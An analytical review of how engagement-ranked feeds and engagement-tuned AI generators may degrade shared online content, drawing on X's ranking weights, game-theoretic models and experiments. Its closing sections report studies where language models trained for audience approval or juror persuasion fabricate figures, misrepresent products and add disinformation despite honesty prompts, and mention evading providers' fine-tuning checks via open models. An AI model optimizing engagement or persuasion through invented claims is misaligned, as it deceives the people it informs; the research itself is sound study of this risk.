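# Does feedback between engagement-optimized generators and recommenders degrade the information commons?

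## The loop and what would count as degradation

A recommender system, or ranker, selects and orders the content a person sees on a social network, video site, news app or online shop, usually by predicting how that person will respond. Engagement means the responses a platform records, such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and return visits. Until recently, people made nearly everything rankers chose from. Generators, which are AI models that produce text, images, audio or video, now supply part of it, and their operators can tune them for engagement too. Some of their output then enters the training data of later models. The concern is that rankers and generators, by shaping the data each other learns from, could leave the shared pool of published content earning high engagement but serving people badly.

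### How a feed works

X, the social network that used to be Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed. In the documentation that X (2026) released in May, the process starts with candidates. One store holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. For posts by strangers, a retrieval model turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and picks the posts that match the history best. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then estimates the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. Liking, replying and clicking are among them, and so are blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

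score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The system sorts the candidates by score and keeps the top of the list.

X added the working weights on 13 August 2026, according to the Russian trade-press report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that release, lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not the number of times people have taken it, so the popular claim that a single report cancels 468 likes is a misreading.

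An example with X's weights and invented probabilities shows what the formula rewards. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a careful explanation of a tax change, a 1% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The score is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.023, or about 0.097. For a taunt about the same tax change, the user has a 4% chance of liking it, a 4% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.02% chance of reporting it. The score is 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.02 − 0.047, or about 0.193. The taunt scores about twice as high, although the user is less likely to like it and more likely to report it.

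JOPR reports several adjustments to the summed scores: a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, posts from strangers lose a quarter of theirs, and one little-seen post from a small account can be raised to around fifteenth place. Of the few thousand candidate posts, 35 reach the screen.

Platforms log what users do next and retrain their models on those logs. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a known flaw in this data. People can respond only to what the system shows them, so a missing click may mean lack of interest or lack of exposure. Items near the top also draw attention regardless of merit. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a policing simulation in which the same flaw compounds. A model sends police to the districts with the most recorded crime, the officers record more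 crime there because that is where they are, and the model uses the new records to send them back. In the long run, the simulated crime map no longer resembles the historical one.

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people want, such as being well informed. A formula that counts blocks and reports is a better proxy than one that counts only clicks, but none of the fifteen actions on X's list measures whether a post was true or whether the reader was glad to have read it. Researchers have tried to optimize for satisfaction or long-term retention instead, but De Pasquale and colleagues note that sparse data and late feedback make this hard in practice.

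### How a generator comes to follow the same signal

An engagement-optimized generator is one that somebody has trained, selected or prompted to produce content that earns more engagement. In fine-tuning, a developer takes an existing model and continues its training on posts that did well, so that it learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts: the model writes, a reward scores the result, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The usual objective is

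maximize E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an output, r(y) is its reward (here, measured or predicted engagement), π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before training. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting.

Selection can raise engagement without any training. A publisher can have a model draft fifty versions of a headline, test them, and keep the winner. If the drafts' engagement follows a bell curve, the best of fifty will on average be a little over two standard deviations above the mean. Selection can also happen without anyone intending it, because accounts whose posts do well tend to keep posting and the others tend to give up. Selection doesn't change the model, so it affects later models only if the winning posts end up in their training data.

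Human creators already behave this way. De Pasquale and colleagues describe them shifting toward formats and topics that draw engagement, often because these are emotionally charged or sensational. Generators make it far cheaper to try each format or topic.

### Four links

Arguments about recommenders have often combined several claims. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, found that researchers had defined those terms in so many ways that their results were not comparable. They proposed splitting the suspected loop between recommendations and beliefs into separate causal steps and testing each one. They judged that every step probably exists in some form, though the effects may be small and may depend on context. Because the studies measured different things, their combined results were not evidence for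 a whole loop.

The loop between rankers and generators splits in the same way:

1. The ranker favours some content over other content of similar worth to users.
2. Creators and generators adapt to what it favours.
3. The published pool changes as a result.
4. Later generators and rankers learn from the changed pool.

Any of these links can fail. A platform can reweight its formula, creators can misread what the formula rewards, a few thousand accounts can adapt without noticeably changing a pool of billions of items, and developers can filter their training data. The ranker's half of the fourth link is close to automatic, since rankers retrain on responses to whatever is in the pool. The generator's half is more open to dispute. It is where model collapse could occur, which is the loss of rare cases, variety or accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model output.

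The strong claim, that feedback degrades the commons, requires all four links to exist and their combined effect to harm users. The strength of each link also matters. Suppose each link multiplies any change that reaches it by a fixed factor, and call the product of the four factors g. A push of size 1 comes back as g, then as g², and so on, and for g below 1 the total is 1/(1 − g). If every link passes on 80%, g is about 0.41 and the loop enlarges the original push by a factor of 1.7, which would matter but would not be runaway growth. If g exceeds 1, the change grows until something stops it. If one link passes on nothing, there is no loop, but the other links can still do harm. For example, a ranker that promotes bait can fill a site with it even if no model trains on that bait.

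Stray and colleagues point out that real loops saturate, because people have limited hours, many rankers include a step that forces some variety, and people also hear from friends and family. The useful question is therefore where the loop settles, but few studies can answer it directly. Pedreschi and colleagues say that researchers would need data on every round's recommendations, users' reactions and the retraining that followed, which platforms seldom release. They also describe a theoretical study in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrowed users' interests, while a growing pool of items slowed the narrowing. Generators enlarge the pool, but the items they add may not differ much from those already in it.

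### The information commons

The idea of information as a commons predates generative AI by decades. Charlotte Hess, a librarian, and Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, helped establish it with *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003), which applied what researchers had learned from fisheries, forests and pastures to scholarly information. At the time, they were worried about enclosure, in which new laws and technologies turn freely available information into private property.

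*Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007) widened the subject to all knowledge. It defines a commons as a shared resource "subject to social dilemmas", such as free riding, where people take the benefits without helping with the upkeep, and it uses "knowledge commons" and "information commons" interchangeably. Levine, a contributor to the book, says such a commons includes artifacts like articles and web pages, facilities like libraries, and ideas. A narrower sense is enough for studying feeds. Here, the information commons is the shared pool of published content that people and models draw on, together with the human contributions that renew it.

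Readers do not use up an article the way cattle use up grass, and Hess and Ostrom stress that useful knowledge tends to gain value as more people share it. But attention is limited, since each post shown in a feed with 35 places takes a place from another. So is the effort of the people who write, answer, correct and edit. Besides enclosure, Hess and Ostrom list pollution, degradation and nonsustainability as typical threats, and these fit the present case better than overgrazing does.

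The commons can degrade in four ways:

- It becomes less accurate, so that more of its items contain false or invented claims.
- It becomes less varied, with fewer distinct subjects, styles and points of view, and fewer rare ones in particular.
- Good material becomes harder to find, even if all of it is still there.
- Fewer people contribute.

Accuracy and variety can move in opposite directions. A pool of information could become more accurate but less varied if generators made fewer mistakes than the average poster but all wrote alike. A fall in contributions may do no visible damage for years, until people ask questions that nobody has written about.

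Shared resources are not ruined by default. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herdsmen who share a pasture will each add cattle until they destroy it. Hess and Ostrom reply that Hardin described land with no rules, used by people who barely communicate, and that many real communities have sustained shared resources with suitable rules and clear boundaries. But they caution that the principles behind those successes came from small, homogeneous groups. They leave open whether the principles hold for something as large as the knowledge commons, and this uncertainty bears directly on feeds.

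### What a misaligned equilibrium is

An equilibrium is a state s in which no party gains by changing course alone. That is, uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) for every party i and every alternative course a open to it, where uᵢ is that party's payoff and s₋ᵢ is what everyone else is doing. The equilibrium is misaligned if the parties could reach another state s′ that would serve users better, meaning W(s′) > W(s), where W is user welfare.

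If two publishers compete for 100 readers and both write carefully, each gets 50. If one switches to bait, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both use bait, each gets 50 again. Each publisher gets more readers by using bait, whatever the other does, so both end up using it and only the readers are worse off. Readers may stay on the platform anyway, because anyone who leaves alone leaves behind the people they came for.

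The platform is also a player, and it can change the payoffs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, which covered an earlier release of the code in 2023, observed that platforms change their weights often. In December 2026, Mick, a user who follows X's code, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the code had labels for posts that fish for replies. X's own description says such posts get no credit for predicted replies, although Mick could not confirm that the last switch was on. If changes like this work, a state full of bait is stable only if the platform would lose too much by making them.

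The information commons could be in good order even if most new pages were machine-made, as long as the pages are good or few people see the poor ones. A misaligned equilibrium could also exist with hardly any AI content, since people were writing clickbait long before generators could. A measured decline does not establish an equilibrium either, because it may be temporary if platforms, creators or readers correct it.

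### Which evidence bears on which link

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorts 144 articles by whether they used real or simulated data and whether they compared groups given different recommendations. Experiments on live platforms can isolate a cause, but the treated group's behaviour still affects the control group. Observational studies cover more ground, though they have trouble separating cause from coincidence. Simulations can run the full loop, but their assumptions may not hold outside the simulation.

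| Evidence | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Formal models of creators competing for attention | Links 1 and 2, and whether a bad state is stable |
| Experiments that train generators on audience response | Link 2 |
| Experiments that train models on model output | Link 4 |
| Studies in which engagement selects the training data | Links 1 and 4 together |
| Simulations of the closed loop | All four links, under stated assumptions |
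| Field experiments and audits of ranking | Link 1, and the effect on users |
| Counts of AI content among published items | Link 3 |
| Counts of AI content in feeds and search results | Links 1 and 3 |
| Measurements of accuracy, variety and human contribution | Link 3, and harm to the commons |

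## Formal models of creators competing for ranked attention

Economists and computer scientists have modeled the first two links of the loop, what the ranker rewards and how creators respond, as a game. Creators choose how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks, such as misleading headlines or needless outrage. The ranker gives attention to whatever earns the most engagement. Quality and tricks both raise engagement, but users gain from quality and lose from tricks. Solving the game shows where the creators' choices settle. The solution can prove that certain assumptions lead to a good or bad outcome, but not that a real platform meets those assumptions.

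### Which cost falls

The simplest version has a single creator. The following case is an invented illustration, not a result from the literature. Let q be the quality of an item and g the amount of trickery in it. Engagement is q + g, and the item's value to users is q − g. Quality costs kq·q²/2 and tricks cost kg·g²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If the creator earns 1 per unit of engagement, then

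profit = q + g − kq·q²/2 − kg·g²/2

and the creator does best by choosing q = 1/kq and g = 1/kg. User value is therefore 1/kq − 1/kg.

| Case | kq | kg | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| AI makes only tricks cheaper | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| AI makes both four times cheaper | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

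Engagement rises in both AI cases, so a platform that measured only engagement would count both as successes, even though users gain in one and lose in the other. Whether users gain or lose depends on relative cost, not volume. A thousand such creators would publish a thousand times as much, but each item would be worth the same. A generator that can write headlines but can't check facts would produce something like the second row, while one that helps as much with research as with headlines would produce the third.

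The ranker can also change the result. If it detected half of the engagement that comes from tricks and gave no credit for that half, the creator in the second row would halve the tricks, and user value would rise from −1 to 0.

The example fixes the reward per unit of engagement, but attention is limited, so the reward should fall as creators produce more engagement. That change alone would reduce quality and tricks in the same proportion and would not change the sign of user value. The example also omits competition between creators, users who leave when content gets bad, and the time a ranker needs to learn which creators are good.

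### Rivals, and users who can leave

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, added rivals and exit. In their game, two or more creators each publish one item. When a user arrives, the platform sets aside any item that would leave this user worse off than going elsewhere, and from the rest it shows the one with the highest engagement. The creator of that item earns 1. All the creators pay their costs, whether or not anyone sees their work. A linear version of the game has

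engagement = q + g

user value = q − g/t + a

cost = q + γ·g

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks, a is the value of an item made with no effort, and γ, which is below 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality.

A creator can win with the least effort by adding tricks until the user is about to leave, then adding just enough quality to make room for more tricks. Quality and tricks therefore rise together. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their own feeds. Angrier tweets had more favourites, but the rank correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support, and favourites are a doubtful measure of quality because they are themselves a form of engagement.

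Less intuitively, the quality of what users consume can fall when tricks become more expensive. No creator will spend more than the prize is worth, so money spent on tricks is not available for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as X has done, because creators would then waste less effort finding out what works.

However, higher quality does not necessarily make users better off. The linear version can be solved by hand for two creators and identical users with t = 1 and a = 1. If tricks take half as much effort as quality, the average item shown has a quality of 0.14 and is worth 0.08 to the user. If tricks take no effort, quality rises to 0.67 but the value to the user falls to zero, because creators use all the extra quality to make room for more tricks.

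Competition also reverses the favorable result in the last row of the table. Suppose tricks initially cost half as much as quality, and AI then cuts both costs to a quarter. User value falls from 0.08 to about 0.005, because creators can now push users to the point of leaving almost every time. They spend the savings on competing with each other rather than on benefiting users.

Random recommendations would serve users better in this example, because creators would have no reason to use tricks and users would get the full value of effortless content, which is 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random choice whenever users are all alike and effortless content has some value to them. If effortless content has no value, users get zero value under both methods.

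The result can change when users differ. Immorlica and colleagues constructed cases in which engagement ranking does better than random choice because there are two groups of users whose tolerance for tricks is not too far apart. An item that is just acceptable to the less tolerant group gives the other group more value than it needs to accept the item. When the groups are further apart, random choice can do better again.

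All of these results assume that users know what an item is worth to them before they consume it, and that they leave as soon as it is worth less than nothing. Under these assumptions, user value can't fall below zero. It can if bait fools users or if leaving means losing touch with friends, as in the table's second row.

### Rankers that learn slowly

Content can be poor even without tricks. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues studied a platform that optimizes for what users actually value, where tricks would gain creators nothing, and found that creators may still stop making an effort.

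In each round of their game, the platform matches a user with a creator before it has any information about that creator's new item. It chooses based on creators' records, using versions of the standard learning algorithms Hedge and EXP3 that account for each user's tastes. The learning rate sets how strongly a difference in records changes the odds of a recommendation. It is typically kept small or reduced over time. But when the rate is low, one good item barely changes a creator's odds in the next round, and creators care less about later rewards.

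For example, suppose that an effort of e reduces a creator's payoff by e², and that creators value each round 10% less than the one before. Under Hedge, an effort of e today raises the chance of a recommendation in any later round by at most e times the learning rate. The later rounds have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so an effort of more than nine times the learning rate loses the creator more than it gains. With a learning rate of 0.01, creators therefore exert an effort of at most 0.09. As the learning rate approaches zero, so do effort and user welfare.

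In the same paper, Hu and colleagues also obtain a favourable equilibrium by changing the algorithm so that it permanently drops any creator who publishes an item below a set standard. The standard must be just below the level at which creators would rather be dropped than meet it. With ten creators and the costs above, that level is 0.3, and creators meet the standard in every round except the last. A more refined algorithm gives each creator a separate standard, suited to a different group of users, so that creators specialise instead of all catering to the average user. In a limiting case with enough creators, no algorithm can do better for users than this one.

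These remedies need more information than most platforms have. The proofs assume that the platform can judge every item, including those it showed to nobody, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether the approach works without this assumption. The proofs also assume a fixed set of creators who plan all their content in advance. Dropping a creator does little to deter someone who can open a new account and fill it with generated content within hours.

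The bad result is also limited to platforms that evaluate an item only by its creator's record, while X's system also uses a representation of the post itself. Hu and colleagues note that such information could improve recommendations.

### Audiences that stop being selective

In the games above, users can tell good content from bad without effort. *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) models the case where this takes effort. In each period, m creators publish one item each. A good item has an extra production cost, but good and poor items earn the same reward per view. Each viewer has time for a fraction σ of the items. Selective viewers incur a search cost, cA, and watch the good items first, while passive viewers take a random sample. Viewers gain bH from a good item and a smaller but still positive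 bL from a poor one. Over time, creators and viewers copy whichever strategy has the higher payoff.

One outcome is always stable: every item is poor and every viewer is passive. Without selective viewers, good items get no more views than poor ones and cost more to make. Without good items, there is nothing to search for. In what Chujyo and colleagues call the collapse regime, everything ends up in this state wherever it starts. The condition is

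m·σ·(1 − σ)·(bH − bL) < cA

The left side is the most a viewer can gain by being selective. Being selective gains a viewer little when good items are rare, because there are few to find, or when nearly all items are good, because a random sample is good too. The gain peaks when there are just enough good items to fill the viewer's time. If even this peak doesn't make up for the effort of searching, selective viewers die out, and then good content does too. Creators' pay does not appear in the condition, so paying them more can't prevent the collapse.

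Outside the collapse regime, good content can last. In one of the paper's examples, 20 creators serve 100 viewers, each with time for half the items. The quality gap is 3 and the search cost is 2. The left side of the condition is 15, far above the search cost. The system settles with about 93% of creators making good content, although only about 4% of viewers are selective. This small share is enough because creators earn much more from views than they spend on making good content. If quality slips, searching becomes more worthwhile, so more viewers do it and good content recovers. Chujyo and colleagues found that the system reaches this state from a wide range of starting points.

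In a third, more fragile outcome, all viewers stay selective but only some creators put effort into good content. This can happen when the effort is large relative to its rewards. The system reaches this state only if it starts with plenty of good content or selective viewers, and otherwise it collapses.

Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that generative AI could push platforms towards collapse by making good items harder to find. More content alone is not enough to cause collapse. Suppose that a viewer has time for 10 items, however many are published, and that the quality gap is 1. Going from 20 items to 100 raises the benefit of being selective from 5 to 9. If the search cost stays at 2, the extra items do no harm. If the search cost is 0.1 per published item, it rises from 2 to 10, which exceeds the benefit, and the system collapses.

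The outcome therefore depends on whether searching takes more effort as the volume of content grows, and good ranking can limit that effort. The model has no engagement ranker, so it can't show whether a real one would help. AI could also cause a collapse by making low-effort content nearly as good as careful work, but viewers would then lose little.

### Generators as rivals

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, made a generator one of the competitors. Each competitor's share of attention equals its share of all content, after an adjustment for quality. The generator learns from human work, so its output depends on the total human output, s:

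AI output = α·s^β

Here α measures how efficiently the generator uses data, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly the generator improves with more data.

When human creators compete with a single generator, humans and AI coexist. For example, if α is 1, β is 0.5 and humans have produced 100 units, the generator produces 10 and gets 9% of the attention. Yao and colleagues proved that there is exactly one equilibrium if, as human content increases, the generator's output grows at least as fast as the audience. In a large market, the AI can reduce total human output only by a limited factor, although some individual creators may do much worse.

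But if anyone can use the generator for free and 50 accounts each publish those 10 units, AI content gets 83% of the attention. For a single topic, Yao and colleagues found an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs switch to AI and the most efficient continue by hand. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, nearly all creators switch.

In the simulations, total human output fell as the generator improved, but the people who remained each produced and earned more. When a single generator competed with humans across several topics, a strong generator drove them out of the popular topics and into niches.

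With several topics and free access to the generator, the market may never settle. Yao and colleagues constructed an example with two creators, A and B. A switches to AI, and B responds by working less. The generator then has less to train on, so A goes back to working by hand. B then switches to AI, and the cycle repeats.

Coexistence depends on the assumption that the generator learns only from human work. Under that assumption, a generator that drives humans out loses its own source of training data, which limits how far it can displace them. Yao and colleagues adopted the assumption because earlier research had found that too much synthetic data causes model collapse. The more developers can train on synthetic data without damage, the weaker this limit is. The modeled generator also has no objective of its own and does not adapt to engagement. Finally, the model measures welfare by creators'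 gains, so an equilibrium that is good by that measure is not necessarily good for users.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion, that without intervention, AI-generated content floods some topics and leaves niches short. In its model, a creator can either pay to make something that suits their own taste or take a free random draw from a generator. Most creators choose the generator, whose output is skewed towards some kinds of content.

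Suppose 80% of users want mainstream content and 20% want a niche, but 95% of the generator's output is mainstream and no one finds it worthwhile to create content by hand. If the model's engagement formula weights users and content equally, engagement per niche user is half what it would be if supply matched demand. Mainstream users engage about 9% more, so total engagement falls by only 3%, which a platform could easily overlook.

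*Why Slop Matters* (2026) makes the opposite argument about niches. Everyone would enjoy some content that nobody makes because the audience is too small to cover the cost, and cheap generation removes this obstacle. The two arguments differ mainly over how much creators steer the AI's output. Chaimanowong assumes that creators who use AI put no significant effort into customising the result, and argues that those who do should count as a separate group. Generators can fill the gaps in supply if a short prompt is enough to get a good niche item, but the gaps widen if most operators publish whatever comes out.

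### When creators' work trains the generator

Generators also let one creator's work help another's. A careful article can become training data, or a model can retrieve it while helping somebody else write. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies how this affects effort. Creators may work less and rely on others' contributions, and the hardest workers may then cut back because their effort helps their rivals. The paper proves that two common ways of dividing attention can fail to produce any stable set of efforts: giving all of it to the best item, and giving each creator a share in proportion to quality.

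The alternative in the paper is to reward each creator for quality at a fixed rate, whatever the others achieve. A rival's improvement then takes nothing away, and it can make a creator's own effort more productive. Suppose that each of two creators produces

quality = own effort × (0.4 + 0.6 × the other's effort)

at a cost of effort²/4, and receives attention equal to half of their quality. The best effort for each is 0.4 plus 0.6 times the other's effort, so both end up at the maximum of 1. Without the spillover, each would stop at 0.4. Ohayon and colleagues prove that rules of this kind always have an equilibrium that is at least as good for every creator as any other equilibrium under the same rule. Finding the rates that produce the most quality is computationally hard, although they give approximate methods for some cases.

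This good result assumes that other people's effort never reduces what a creator gains from their own. In both of the paper's main examples, a creator who makes no effort produces nothing of value, however good everyone else's work is. That fits a writer who uses AI as a research assistant, but it fits less well when a one-line prompt produces a finished post, because the creator can then do nearly as well without trying. The result also requires the platform to be able to measure quality, and engagement does not measure it.

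Paying creators for their training data can reduce their audience. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace similar to a stock-photo site, where customers can buy a creator's picture or prompt the site's own AI. There are two creators, one better than the other. The site sets one price for creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. If a creator leaves, the site loses the right to train on that creator's work.

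Without payment for data, the site has to make sure that the weaker creator sells enough to stay, so it keeps the price of creators' pictures down. When it shares AI revenue with creators, the weaker one will stay without selling anything. The site can then raise the price of human work, and customers move to AI. The paper's formulas give these results for one of its numerical examples:

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
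|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' pictures | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Stronger creator's share of sales | 35% | 7.5% |
| Weaker creator's share of sales | 5% | 0% |
| AI's share of sales | 60% | 92.5% |

The AI's quality and price are the same in both columns. Both creators are better off because their share of AI revenue more than makes up for lost sales. Total surplus, the combined gains of customers, creators and the site, also rises because the AI matches individual tastes. Customers are worse off because they pay more for creators' pictures or switch to AI pictures priced at the most they would pay.

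The effect is weaker when the AI is hard to steer. If customers have to put in enough effort to get the picture they want, the weaker creator starts selling again. The model describes a shop with prices, so it does not carry over directly to a free feed, but it shows how human work could remain in the training data while hardly anyone sees it.

In Chaimanowong's model, by contrast, payment increases the amount of new human work. The platform pays extra for high-value content without checking whether AI made it. A person working by hand can aim for such content, while a random draw from the generator often misses it. Chaimanowong's platform pays for content that its users lack, whereas the site in Luo and colleagues' model pays for access to training data, which creators can supply without selling anything.

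### Whether the platform would change the rules

Immorlica and colleagues found a case in which ranking by engagement produces less engagement than ranking by quality would. In this case, tricks are free and users fall into many groups with very different tolerance for them. Under engagement ranking, a creator can realistically compete for only one group at a time, so each creator has little to gain and invests little. Under quality ranking, a single good item can win every group. A platform with a varied audience might therefore gain by ranking by quality instead, if it can find a usable measure of quality. When users are all alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking, so the platform no longer has this incentive to change.

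The models also differ on whether platforms have an incentive to repair the content supply. Chaimanowong found that the right payments to creators can raise the platform's own profit. In Luo and colleagues' marketplace, the platform may prefer not to pay for data when creators' costs are low, because letting creators make a few sales is cheaper than sharing AI revenue. Platforms may not have an incentive to require AI labels either. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, found that requiring creators to disclose AI use is best for a platform only when AI content has moderate value and saves creators a moderate amount. As AI improves beyond that range, the platform does better by relaxing enforcement and eventually giving it up.

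## Experiments that train generators on audience response

In most of the games above, people choose how much trickery to put into an item, but a generator can learn tricks that nobody chose. If misleading posts win more of the audience than honest ones, and a developer trains a model on the winning posts, the model learns to mislead even when prompted to be accurate. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly with small models and simulated audiences. Meta has used the same kind of training in a product with real users, but has published results only for clicks and for advertisers' use of the product.

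### Learning from a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. Every prompt included an instruction to be honest. For example, the social media prompt was to write a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

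GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters. For each source text, the model in training wrote two messages, and every character commented on both and picked one. El and Zou used the results in two ways:

- **Rejection fine-tuning** keeps the message that most characters picked, discards the other, and trains the model to imitate the winner and the reasoning that led to it.
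- **Text feedback** does the same, and also trains the model to predict the characters' comments.

In symbols, text feedback minimizes

−log π(winner | source) − Σ log π(commentᵢ | source, both messages)

where π is the probability that the model gives to a text and the sum runs over the 20 characters. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. A training run took one to two hours on a single data-centre GPU, so a small firm could easily afford one.

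The trained models then competed with their original versions for the audience's votes. A model with no advantage would win 50% of the time. After text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% of the contests between social media posts and Llama won 52.4%. In sales, Qwen won 50.5% and Llama 55.9%. In elections, Qwen won 53.0% and Llama 54.9%.

El and Zou had a larger model, GPT-4o, check the messages for five kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the share of messages it flagged, with the relative change in brackets:

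| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+13%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+9%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
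| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

The largest relative increase, 189%, means that about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 test posts contained disinformation after training, up from about 17. Llama's count fell from about 80 to about 57, still more than Qwen's, although Llama's posts also became more popular with the audience.

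The judge counted as disinformation only numbers and other quantitative claims that did not appear in the source. It would therefore miss an invented quotation but flag a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere. In one case, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, and Qwen or Llama, after text feedback, wrote that the bombing had killed 80 people. This error would leave a reader little worse informed.

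The judge's mistakes also matter when the rates are this low. Human annotators agreed with it on 18 of 20 examples for each behaviour except encouragement of unsafe acts, where they agreed on 16. Such small samples can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%, which would be as large as some of the rates in the table. However, false alarms should affect the original and trained models about equally, so the differences between the models are more reliable than the rates themselves.

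The competition may not have caused all of the changes. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation in sales by 57% but its win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages, so some of the extra misrepresentation may come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing, regardless of how the examples are chosen. The published error margins don't resolve this because they come from running the judge three times, not from repeating the training.

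### What a simulated audience leaves out

The 20 characters were an unusual audience. The published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Trained models still won more votes, and populism and misrepresentation still rose for both models under both methods. Most of the other results did not replicate. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, while disinformation in posts and encouragement of unsafe acts each fell in three of the four cases.

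After training with text feedback, between 4.8% and 5.7% of posts contained disinformation for both models and both audiences, although the starting shares ranged from 1.7% to 7.8%. Training may move models towards the amount of numerical detail that GPT-4o-mini favors, rather than steadily increasing how much they invent, but four runs are too few to tell.

El and Zou also checked the sales results with 38 people, who compared pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama and one by Llama after text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This preference is statistically significant, but the test treats every choice as independent, even though each participant made about 24.

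This is good evidence that a simulated audience can teach a model to write copy that people prefer, but not that the harms carry over to real audiences. El and Zou did not ask participants to look for false claims, and the model they preferred misrepresented products in 2.60% of pitches, only slightly more than the original model's 2.28%. They also did not test the posts or campaign statements on people.

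Real audiences might also discourage fabrication. The simulated users saw two posts but not the article behind them, so they had no way to spot a wrong figure. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication. Because a later correction does not undo a like, the effect depends on how many users check a post before they click or share.

Model providers can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini as a writer, OpenAI's system rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. Anyone using an open model can avoid such checks.

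### Rewarding a change of mind

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) uses records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, because invented claims are easier to identify when the full set of true claims is known. Each case has a fixed list of evidence. One language model plays the prosecutor, who sees the list, and another plays a juror, who doesn't. After each of three speeches, the juror reports the probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%.

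Wei and colleagues trained two prosecutors, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,121 cases. The reward was

final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

where the format score only checks that the answer has the right layout. On 100 new cases with a stubborn juror, the average gain in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Since the juror started at 0.1, both models ended up with a juror about 96% sure of guilt. Meanwhile, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

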